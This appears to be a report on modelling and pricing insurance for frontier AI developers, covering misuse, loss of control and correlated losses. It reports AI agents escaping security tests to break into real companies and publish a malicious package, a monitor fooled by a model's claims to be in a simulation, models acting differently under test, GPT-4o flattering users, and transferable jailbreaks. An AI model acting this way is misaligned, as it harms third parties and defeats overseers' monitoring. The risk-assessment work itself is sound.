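| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a company builds or uses a model breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement |
| Output generation failure | A person relies on a wrong or harmful answer | Deloitte's partial refund for a A$440,000 government report with invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | An AI system itself takes a harmful decision | The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
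| Physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A $243m verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI to deceive people or attack computers | The theft of $25.6m from Arup |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model fails or becomes unavailable | Anthropic's Fable 5, which the US government forced offline in June 2026 |

This is a useful checklist, but CyberCube designed it for insurers of all kinds of business. In most of the examples, someone other than the developer of a general-purpose model paid. Deloitte refunded its own client, Tesla was sued as a car maker, and Arup lost its own money. A developer's insurer has to work out which events in each family would lead to claims against the developer. Laux and colleagues also give no frequencies, so an insurer cannot set a price from the list alone.

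A catastrophe model for a developer needs separate entries for large-scale misuse and loss of control. In large-scale misuse, someone deliberately uses an AI model to cause mass harm, for example with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. In loss of control, an AI system takes harmful actions that its developer did not intend and cannot quickly stop. CyberCube's families include parts of both. For example, CyberCube lists biological agents under physical perils, along with a factory robot that fell on a worker. Biological attacks and factory accidents differ so much in frequency and size that a combined average would describe neither. A modeller who moves biological attacks into the misuse category must also remove them from physical perils to avoid counting them twice.

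An insurer of the developer may have better data than an insurer of its customers. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what the company uses it for. Anthropic can see much more about how customers use Claude from its own records, although privacy promises to those customers may limit what it can share. A developer that lets anyone download its model has no such records for the copies that others run.

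### From test results to a yearly rate

Nobody has a record of AI disasters from which to take a frequency, but a modeller can break the frequency into smaller links, as engineers do for reactors. If a model does not change the number of attempts, the extra disasters it causes through misuse each year are:

Attempts × chance of getting the model's help × (chance of success with help − chance without)

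Suppose that capable groups make five attempts a year, that 20% of the attempts get past the AI model's safeguards, and that the AI's help raises the chance of success for those attempts from 0.1% to 0.6%. The AI then adds 5 × 20% × 0.5% = 0.005 disasters a year, or one every 200 years on average.

Different evidence bears on each link:

- Capability tests measure whether a model can carry out the steps of an attack.
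- Red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards, helps to estimate how many attackers would get help.
- Incident reports show how often people try.
- Expert elicitation fills the gaps, especially between a test score and success in the real world.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes combining such evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that lead into it. When a new model scores higher on a hacking test, the network updates every estimate that depends on the score.

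Trout and colleagues want insurers to go further and use test scores as a pricing input, which they call "quasi-actuarial" data. Insurers usually offer a little cover and expand it as claims come in, but Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for AI because the claims will always come from older models. Test results are available before a model has caused any claims, but someone still has to convert the scores into amounts of money.

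### A risk model for AI-assisted ransomware

The most detailed public attempt at that conversion comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyber attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the general approach, which has six steps:

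1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these factors for a world without useful AI.
4. Choose tests that indicate how much an AI model could help. The researchers used Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of 40 hacking tasks.
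5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times and multiply them to get a distribution of yearly damage.

One scenario involves criminal groups of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. For an attack to succeed, the group has to complete a chain of steps, including getting into the network (60%), running its code (50%), gaining wider permissions (70%) and encrypting the data (80%). Multiplying all the steps gives a 6.4% chance of success. Simulated experts, described below, then estimated the effect of the best AI models of late 2025:

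| | Without AI | With AI, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 4 to 58 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Total damage per year | $102m | $8.8m to $1.75bn |

The figure without AI is 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, and it also relies heavily on judgement. The researchers found no data on how many attacks such a group attempts. Three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and they chose 200. Choosing 400 would have doubled the yearly damage.

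With AI, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each, so for the full set of nine scenarios the researchers used a language model prompted to answer as five kinds of expert. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the damage were much higher than the simulated experts', in some cases over ten times as high. The simulated experts' estimates also implied that AI would reduce the damage in two of the nine scenarios, partly because their ranges were narrower than those in the original estimates.

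Murray and colleagues advise against using the numbers for decisions. Insurers face a further problem, because the range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion describes uncertainty about the average year and does not show how bad a single year could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model extreme events separately and that decision-makers might prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss, which an exceedance probability curve would show.

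The figures also cover the damage from all such attacks, whichever AI model the criminals used. To estimate one developer's liability, an insurer needs three more numbers. For example, if AI raises the yearly damage from $100 million to $300 million, criminals use this developer's model to cause a quarter of the increase, and victims can establish liability for 5% of that quarter, then the developer's expected liability is $2.5 million a year.

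Finally, the model assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, because determined criminals can currently get past most safeguards. It also ignores any improvement in defences. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get past safeguards. An insurer would need this factor, because safeguards are the part of the chain that a developer controls and could earn a discount for.

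### What a laboratory trial can measure

Experiments can replace expert opinion for some links. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI models. The two groups had similar experience beforehand, with average scores of 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30. The trial found no significant difference in how many completed a core set of biology tasks.

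This measures the last term of the misuse formula, the difference that a model's help makes, but only for novices and only for some of the steps towards a weapon. A small effect could also have gone undetected. If AI doubled novices' success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with about 76 people in each group would have only a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The result is also out of date because it applies to models from mid-2025. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, that length will grow 16-fold in 16 months. An insurer relying on such trials would have to pay for new ones, or require the developer to provide them, for each new generation of models.

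### Break-ins during safety tests

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find information that would help them pass the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents exploited one other outside service, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case and that Google's Gemini broke into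 three companies.

Anthropic's disclosures are the most useful for a modeller because they include the number of tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) found three incidents across six of 141,006 test runs. The models had to break into fictional companies and retrieve hidden data. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In four runs, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of customer or other production data. Another model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before it was removed.

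Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. That makes seven runs in total, but the rate depends enormously on the denominator:

| Runs with a break-in | Runs or transcripts searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
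| 7 | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |

Neither rate applies to ordinary use. In the tests, the models were told to attack something, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it applies to released models. But customers use models far more than testers do, and some incidents may go unnoticed. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins themselves. The seven runs are also not independent, because the same outside company built all the tests involved.

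The incidents also provide little information about cost. Anthropic gave no dollar figure for the damage. Even if each affected organisation spent $1 million on its response, the total would be far too small to affect a policy meant for disasters.

As with near misses at reactors, a modeller would need to know the chance that each incident would have become a disaster. With four incidents a year, a chance of one in 1,000 would imply a disaster every 250 years, and a chance of one in 100,000 would imply one every 25,000 years. Nuclear analysts could calculate such chances from the failure rates of pumps and generators, but no comparable rates exist yet for the safeguards around AI models.

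Anthropic has made a start by checking which safeguards would have stopped the first three incidents. The filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and those in one of its coding products would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the malicious package because it accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation.

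A fault tree shows why that failure is worrying. In an invented example, one monitor misses 5% of dangerous actions and another misses 10%. If they fail independently, only 0.5% of dangerous actions get past both. But if the same misleading reasoning gets past both monitors in another 2% of cases, the total rises fivefold, to about 2.5%. The shared cause then accounts for most of the risk, as with contaminated fuel at a reactor.

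The incidents also led to a test that could help an insurer compare models. Anthropic recreated the task in a simulation and found that Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the package, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Reducing the loss-of-control part of the premium by five eighths for the newer models would be right only if the ratio were the same outside the simulation. Anthropic is cautious about this because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but by September it attributed them partly to the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. An insurer that had used the first explanation would have given too much credit for fixing the internet connection.

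### Borrowing the size of losses from other disasters

As with terrorism, damage is easier to estimate than frequency. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) argue that a biological or cyber attack does much the same kind of damage whether or not AI was involved, so insurers can reuse the estimates they already make for other disasters. They propose an annual exercise like the one the US Treasury runs for terrorism. The terrorism programme costs only about $4 million to $7 million a year. In one of its scenarios, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

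Several events from earlier sections could serve as starting points:

| AI event | Comparable event | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to a widely used model | CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4bn for Fortune 500 companies |
| AI-assisted malware that spreads by itself | NotPetya, 2017 | About $10bn |
| Biological attack | Simulated release of 75 kg of anthrax in Philadelphia | $216bn |
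| Attack on critical infrastructure | Simulated attack on nuclear power plants | Over $240bn |

This is a reasonable way to estimate damage, although AI could make an attack larger than its precedent, for example by hitting more targets at once. Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI disasters might be much larger than most terrorist attacks and could trigger one another. Loss of control has no obvious precedent, so a modeller first has to specify what the AI system does, such as disabling a power grid, and can then estimate the damage from the cost of a blackout.

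A developer would not necessarily be liable for all the damage a failure causes. For example, most of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage was lost business, which people who have no contract with the company at fault often cannot recover under US law. If victims could recover 10% of a $10 billion loss, the developer would owe $1 billion. The Treasury's exercise leaves out liability claims, so anyone running an AI version would need to ask insurers and lawyers about them.

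Wider economic damage is an even worse measure of what a developer would owe. Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Governments would have good reason to prepare for this, but few of the people who lost income would have a claim against the developer.

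### A price for $1 billion of cover

A hypothetical policy shows how the remaining uncertainty affects the price. It pays up to $1 billion a year, and every successful claim is assumed to use the full limit. Two underwriters estimate the risk differently. Their estimates are invented and do not describe a real developer.

The first thinks that the developer's models will cause serious harm once in 20 years on average, and that courts will hold it liable in 60% of cases. The expected loss is:

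1/20 × 60% × $1 billion = $30 million a year

The second thinks that serious harm will occur once in 1,000 years and that the chance of liability is 10%:

1/1,000 × 10% × $1 billion = $0.1 million a year

An insurer that finds both views equally plausible would take the average, about $15 million. Adding a risk load of 0.3 standard deviations, as in the earlier examples, gives these premiums:

| | Higher view | Lower view | Equal weights |
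|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a claim | 3% | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| Expected yearly loss | $30m | $0.1m | $15m |
| Risk load | $51m | $3m | $37m |
| Premium before expenses | $81m | $3m | $52m |

Nearly all of the $15 million comes from the higher view, so even replacing the second underwriter's estimate with zero would make almost no difference. The weights matter much more. Giving the higher view a weight of 10% instead of 50% lowers the expected loss to about $3 million. Using the geometric average of the two views instead gives $1.7 million.

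A premium of $52 million would therefore earn the insurer far too little for the capital it puts at risk if the higher view is right, and would be about 17 times too high if the lower view is right. The developer probably knows more about its own models than the insurer does, and it is more likely to accept the price if it privately agrees with the higher view.

Evidence would take a long time to accumulate. After ten years without serious harm, an insurer that started with equal weights should still give the higher view a weight of about 38%, and its expected loss would fall only from $15 million to $11 million. By then the developer would be selling quite different models.

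The capital requirement is simpler, because the insurer cannot lose more than $1 billion in a year on this policy. The 1-in-200 loss is the full $1 billion in the higher view and zero in the lower view, where a claim is expected less than once in 200 years. A cautious insurer can hold $1 billion, or pass some of the risk to reinsurers, without deciding which view is right.

One of the simplifications raises the expected loss and another lowers it. If half of the successful claims cost $200 million and the rest used the full limit, the expected loss in the higher view would fall from $30 million to $18 million. If the policy also covered legal fees, the insurer would pay even when the developer won. At $100 million for each successful defence, the expected loss in the lower view would almost double, because the developer is assumed to win 90% of the time in that view.

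### What limits and exclusions change

The $1 billion limit removes most of the uncertainty about severity. For the developer and the victims, however, the full size of the bill is crucial. Suppose that every successful claim is worth $20 billion:

| Limit | Expected yearly payout, higher view | Expected yearly payout, lower view | Share of the claim insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $30m | $0.1m | 5% |
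| $5bn | $150m | $0.5m | 25% |
| $20bn | $600m | $2m | 100% |

The payout under the higher view is 300 times the payout under the lower view at every limit. A low limit makes a pricing mistake affordable for the insurer, but it does not make the price more accurate. It also leaves 95% of the claim to the developer, or to the victims if the developer cannot pay.

Exclusions lower the expected loss by reducing the number of events the policy covers. Suppose that misuse by outsiders accounts for 60% of the expected loss in the higher view, loss of control for 20%, and model failures in customers' businesses for the remaining 20%. Excluding misuse would cut the expected loss from $30 million to $12 million, and excluding loss of control as well would cut it to $6 million. With both exclusions, the policy would be much cheaper but would no longer cover the disasters for which a developer most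 needs insurance.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers of AI agents exclude, for now, losses that arise when a supplier's model fails. This makes sense for a bank's or retailer's policy, since one faulty model could trigger thousands of such policies. The same exclusion would make little sense in a developer's policy, because the model that fails is the developer's own.

Insurers also cannot be sure that an exclusion will hold. Leung and colleagues note that AI can be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed or part of the background. If a criminal exploits a design flaw in a model, the insurer will call the loss misuse and the developer will call it a defect. If courts sided with the developer in half of the excluded misuse cases, the expected loss would be $21 million instead of $12 million. The insurer's losses would then depend less on what attackers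 do and more on how courts rule, as happened with business interruption cover in the pandemic.

### Which measurement would help most

The gap between the two underwriters comes from several disagreements, which multiply. One can split the rate of serious harm into the number of serious incidents a year and the chance that each becomes a disaster:

| | Lower view | Higher view | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
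| Serious incidents per year | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Chance that an incident becomes a disaster | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 10 |
| Chance of liability | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Expected yearly loss | $0.1m | $30m | 300 |

In this example, the most valuable thing to measure is the chance that an incident becomes a disaster. If the underwriters agreed on this chance, the ratio between their expected losses would fall from 300 to 30. Agreeing on liability instead would reduce the ratio to 50, and agreeing on the number of incidents would reduce it to 60. The order could change with other numbers, but developers can already investigate how incidents escalate, while rulings on liability may take years.

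They could do so by replaying real incidents with different safeguards on, and recording which safeguards stop the model and how much damage it could do before anyone intervenes. Anthropic's checks on its first three incidents are a small version of this. An insurer would need many more incidents, from several developers, and would want outsiders to run the replays. It would also have to allow for models that behave differently when they detect a test.

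A 30-fold range would still be too wide to set a premium confidently. The replays would be more useful for setting discounts, like those insurers give for hurricane shutters. If they showed that a new safeguard halves the chance of an incident becoming a disaster, the expected loss would halve in both views.

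## Correlated losses across developers, customers and insurers

An insurer that could price one developer's policy correctly would still need to know which other losses might occur in the same year. Insurance is cheapest to provide when losses are many, small and unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. It expects 50 losses a year, or $500 million. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than about $700 million only once in 200 years, so funds of 1.4 times the expected loss are enough for nearly every year. A pool of frontier AI developers would have only a few members, each of which could suffer an enormous loss.

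### Five developers in one pool

Suppose that five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is 5 × 1% × $10 billion = $0.5 billion a year, whether the losses are unrelated or all come from one cause. The bad years are very different:

| | Independent causes | Partly shared cause | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
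| Chance of any loss in a year | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1% |
| Chance of losing more than $10bn | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 1-in-200 loss | $10bn | $30bn | $50bn |
| Premium before expenses | $1.2bn | $1.5bn | $2.0bn |

In the middle column, a shared flaw appears once in 100 years on average and then has a 60% chance of causing a disaster at each developer. Each developer also has a 0.4% yearly chance of a disaster from causes specific to that developer. The premiums include the usual risk load of 0.3 standard deviations.

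Even with independent causes, the pool has to survive a loss 20 times its yearly average, because five members are too few to smooth out the losses. If the insurer assumes independence when the developers share one cause, it still estimates the average loss correctly, but its premium is about 40% too low and it holds only a fifth of the capital it needs.

An insurer would probably find its loss record reassuring, even if a single shared cause could trigger losses across all its policies. Such a pool is more dangerous than one with independent causes, but its chance of going ten years without a loss is higher, at about 90% compared with 60%.

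An insurer that looks only at the 1-in-200 loss can also miss the effect of correlation. If a flaw that hits all five developers occurs on average once in 250 years, and their other losses are independent, the 1-in-200 loss is still $10 billion. If the flaw occurs once in 150 years, it rises to $50 billion. An insurer unsure which frequency is right should look at the whole loss curve.

### Shared models and data centres

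Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of AI model deployments. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud services that AI agents run on. A defect or outage at any of these companies can therefore affect thousands of businesses at once.

Some such defects have already occurred. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model was flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer records from every AI agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. According to Trout and colleagues, security researchers found most of the known flaws like these before anyone exploited them on a large scale.

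A model can also become unavailable for political reasons, as Anthropic's Fable 5 did three days after its release. It returned on July 1, according to Laux and colleagues.

Different developers' services can also fail on the same day. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on September 3, 2026, which Walker called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). Ticong compared the companies' incident records in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026) and found that the three services were affected simultaneously for 93 minutes. That figure may overstate the overlap, because OpenAI said it fixed its first fault after 34 minutes, although more errors followed (Xinhua, *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*, 2026).

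SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "compute partners". It did not name them, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of a SpaceXAI data centre in that city. Two competing developers can therefore depend on the same supplier, and an insurer that looked only at company names would miss this.

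Anthropic said only that it had an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that some users suggested people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. That is possible but unproven, and Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

The outages probably cost insurers little. The longest, Grok's, lasted 3 hours and 37 minutes, which is shorter than the waiting period in most cyber policies. An earlier outage at Amazon's cloud business was more expensive. CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million, which would still raise cyber insurers' loss ratios by only a few percentage points.

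Businesses probably now depend on AI enough for it to cause a widespread insured loss by itself, though modellers used to doubt this. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, from about 2025, reports that CyberCube and its competitor Cyence both thought too few businesses relied on AI, and too little of those businesses' revenue depended on it. Their test was sensible, but business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, and CyberCube itself now lists AI models among the technologies whose failure could hit many companies at once.

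### Weaknesses that different models share

Models from different companies can also fail in the same way because they resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would have led them to agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This matters to an insurer of frontier developers because those companies make the most accurate models.

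Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excess agreement can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for tempting answers by checking how often other models made the same mistake. On their scale, 0 is no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum.

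Researchers measured how similar 38 models were by compressing their answers to unrelated questions in pairs. A pair compresses into less space when the two texts share many patterns. The most similar pairs of models scored 0.167 on shared errors, and the least similar scored 0.086. Using dissimilar models may therefore reduce shared errors considerably, but some excess agreement remains.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures are less alarming than they look, because forecasters' errors can be highly correlated without any shared flaw in reasoning. For example, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be wrong by the same amount each time.

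Exam questions and forecasts are also far removed from disasters. A transferable jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards of several developers' models, is a weakness more relevant to liability. Trout and colleagues list demonstrations of such jailbreaks and of malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another, but none had caused a major loss.

An attacker needs only one model, so a jailbreak that worked on all five developers' models would not necessarily cause five disasters. Several developers would face losses at the same time if several groups used the jailbreak before the developers fixed it, or if one group used several models and the victims sued every developer involved.

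### Agents that affect one another

AI agents can also jointly cause losses that none of them would have caused alone. Trout and colleagues cite three basic patterns: agents fail to coordinate, pursue conflicting goals, or cooperate against people's interests. Feedback can make each pattern worse, as when trading programs react to one another's sales and crash a market.

The evidence so far comes from experiments and minor incidents. In one study, the same scam targeted two agents, and each correctly judged it to be fake. They then agreed with each other instead of checking independently, which left them overconfident about the security of the system they oversaw. In early 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot found those posts when it searched the web, which made the persona easier to bring out again.

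These incidents justify adding such events to a catastrophe model as scenarios, but they don't provide a yearly rate. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study these failures full time. Liability would also be uncertain. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent drive a price to an absurd level while each works as designed, a victim may struggle to show that either developer's model was defective.

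### One failure, many policies

So far the losses have fallen on developers, but the same failure can produce claims under their customers' policies. Suppose that a faulty update to a popular model causes agents at thousands of businesses to send wrong payments, delete records and, in a few factories, override safety settings. The invented insurance bill might look like this:

| Policy | Claims | Average payment | Total |
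|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's liability | 1 | $1bn (full limit) | $1.0bn |
| Deployers' professional liability, for clients' losses | 2,000 | $500,000 | $1.0bn |
| Deployers' cyber, for lost income and data | 5,000 | $100,000 | $0.5bn |
| Deployers' general liability, for injuries | 100 | $3m | $0.3bn |
| Directors' and officers' liability, for shareholder lawsuits | 20 | $10m | $0.2bn |
| Total | | | $3.0bn |

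An insurer that tracked only the developer's policy would count only a third of the total. Different departments of the same insurer may have sold the other policies without knowing that the customers used the same model. Insurers that pay deployers' claims may also sue the developer to get their money back. They would usually face the same contractual limits as the deployers, but anything they recovered would add to the developer's losses.

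Laux and colleagues offer insurers a blank grid for finding such overlaps, with their six event families as rows and eleven types of policy as columns. The insurer marks each combination as covered, excluded or unclear. "Unclear" may be the most common answer, since Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent cover. The completed grid would show which policies could respond, but the insurer would also need to estimate how many claims each would receive.

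### Insurers' own investments

Insurers invest their capital and the premiums they have not yet paid out, so an AI disaster could reduce the value of those investments just as claims arrive. Trout and colleagues warn that investors might suddenly pull out of AI if the public lost trust in it.

A hypothetical insurer has $30 billion of investments and owes policyholders $22 billion, which leaves $8 billion of capital. If it had sold all the policies in the table, the claims would reduce its capital to $5 billion. Its investments include $6 billion of shares and $15 billion of corporate bonds. If the shares also fell by 30% and the bonds by 6%, it would lose another $2.7 billion, leaving $2.3 billion of capital. The market fall would nearly double the insurer's total loss, from $3 billion to $5.7 billion, without any change in the policies.

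This scenario is hypothetical, but COVID-19 is a precedent for claims and market losses arriving together. Liability insurers have some protection because they often pay claims over several years, so they may not have to sell investments while prices are low. This helps less if prices do not recover or if regulators demand more capital immediately. An insurer can reduce the overlap between its claims and its investment losses by holding fewer shares in AI companies and their suppliers, but losses from a general recession would be harder to avoid.

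### What makes failures less correlated

Customers of the same developer do not always use the same model. Trout and colleagues point out that developers offer several families of models, such as small, fast ones and slower ones that reason at length, and that these families fail in different ways. An error in one may not affect the others, although all of them could go offline together if they run in the same data centre.

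Most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from another provider, according to Trout and colleagues. Ticong warns that a backup works only if someone has set up the switch in advance, and suggests temporarily removing the main model to test whether employees can still do their work. On September 3, a company that used Claude with ChatGPT as its backup could have lost access to both.

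A backup is also of little use when nobody notices that an answer is wrong. A program can detect that a model has stopped responding and switch to another. But AI agents often appear to work normally while making plausible mistakes, so the business may keep using the faulty model for weeks.

Fast patching reduces correlation over time. Asbestos remained in buildings for decades, while AI companies rebuild much of their technology every few months. If a flaw causes 100 claims a day, fixing it after three days instead of 30 prevents 2,700 claims. But frequent updates can introduce new flaws, and a patch cannot undo a leak or attack that has already happened.

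### Limits, exclusions and tracking

Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently control accumulation mainly with low limits and exclusions. An aggregate limit caps what one policy pays in a year, but not the total across policies. An insurer with 1,000 AI policies of $25 million each could in principle owe $25 billion after one failure. The insurer can cap the combined limits of customers who rely on the same developer, and stop selling to such customers once it reaches that cap. Those it turns away have to find cover elsewhere or go without.

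Insurers can also set a sublimit, a lower maximum payout for one kind of loss. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to introduce sublimits for failures of widely used models. Suppose 2,000 deployers each lose $1 million in such a failure, and each policy pays at most $250,000 for it. The insurers then pay $500 million instead of $2 billion, and the deployers bear the other $1.5 billion.

If insurers excluded all failures of an upstream model, they would pay nothing and deployers would bear the full $2 billion. Deployers could recover little of that from the developer under its usual contract terms.

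Trout and colleagues note that insurers need detailed logs to enforce such an exclusion, showing whether the developer's model or the deployer's instructions caused the loss. An exclusion in an AI policy also does not remove silent cover from the same customer's cyber or professional liability policy.

Exposure tracking would help an insurer decide where to set its ceilings. It would record which AI developers, cloud services and software tools each customer relies on, much like the dependency maps in cyber models. Trout and colleagues report that nobody systematically tracks this information across the market. An insurer would also want to know about backups and shared data centres, because two customers with different developers may still depend on the same data centre.

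Tracking alone does not reduce losses, and an insurer that discovers a concentration may have few ways to avoid it. If its customers resemble the wider market, the three largest developers will together account for over three-quarters of its exposure. It could turn away many of their users, but those businesses would then have to bear the risk themselves.

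## Errors in the model and in the data behind it

The calculations for AI developers have so far taken their probabilities as given. An insurer would have to choose those probabilities without a single disaster to check them against. It could go wrong in four ways, which call for different remedies:

| Error | Example from an earlier section | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | Ransomware attempts per group, set at 200 a year when another rough calculation gave 400 | More observations of the same kind |
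| Wrong structure | Treating five developers' losses as independent when they share one cause | A year in which several losses arrive together |
| Missing event | CrowdStrike's faulty update, in models built around attacks | Often only the event itself |
| Risk that changes after someone measures it | Attackers who come to need three days instead of 30 to exploit a flaw | Repeated measurement |

More data reliably corrects wrong parameters, but not other kinds of error. Leaving an event out of the model amounts to giving it a probability of zero, however carefully the modeller has estimated everything else. For example, if the listed events give an average annual loss of $10 million, but the list omits an event that would cost $5 billion once in 500 years, the true average is $20 million.

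People can also misuse a sound model. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a white paper by a working party of insurers, modelling firms and Oxford academics, argues that how people use a model can matter far more than its mathematics. For example, some insurers disbelieved their own models before Hurricane Andrew.

### What a clean record can show

Frontier AI has gone about four years without a disaster, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If disasters arrive independently at a constant yearly rate r, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

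r = 3.0 ÷ T

| Years without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75, or three every four years |
| 20 | 0.15, or one in about 7 years |
| 100 | 0.03, or one in 33 years |
| 600 | 0.005, or one in 200 years |

Confirming an annual rate below 1 in 200, a common benchmark for capital, would take about 600 years without a disaster. Anyone who believes the rate is much lower than the bound of 0.75 needs grounds other than the record so far, though the bound doesn't mean that disasters are likely to be that frequent.

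Pooling five developers' records over four years gives 20 developer-years, which would lower the bound for each developer to 0.15 if their risks were independent. But if the same flaw could cause a disaster at all five, the pooled record provides little more evidence than four years from a single developer.

A rising risk weakens the evidence further. If the rate of disasters has doubled every year, most of the four years without one provide little evidence about the current risk, because the models of 2023 were much less dangerous than today's. The clean record is then consistent with a rate of up to 3.2 disasters next year.

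Near misses are more common, but the same arithmetic applies to them. None of the seven test runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems became a disaster. Even if the runs had been independent, which they were not, the chance that such a break-in escalates could still be anything below about 35%. The runs are therefore consistent with both invented underwriters' estimates, 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000.

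### Losses without a stable average

The size of losses can be as hard to estimate as their frequency. Many catastrophe losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A common way to describe them is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m ÷ x)^a

where m is the smallest possible loss and a is the tail exponent. If a is 2, losses above $1 billion are a hundredth as common as losses above $100 million. If a is 1, they are a tenth as common.

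The average loss is a × m ÷ (a − 1) when a is greater than 1. When a is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because losses grow in size at least as fast as they become rarer. Insurers can still calculate an average from past claims, but it never converges on a fixed value, because new record losses keep pushing it up.

A policy limit makes the insurer's expected payment finite. With a smallest loss of $10 million, the average payment per event is:

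| Policy limit | Exponent 2 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $19m | $33m | $53m |
| $1bn | $20m | $56m | $190m |
| $10bn | $20m | $79m | $622m |
| $100bn | $20m | $102m | $1,990m |

Raising the limit above $100 million adds almost nothing to the expected payment if the exponent is 2. If the exponent is 0.5, each tenfold increase in the limit more than triples the expected payment, so the choice of limit then largely determines the price.

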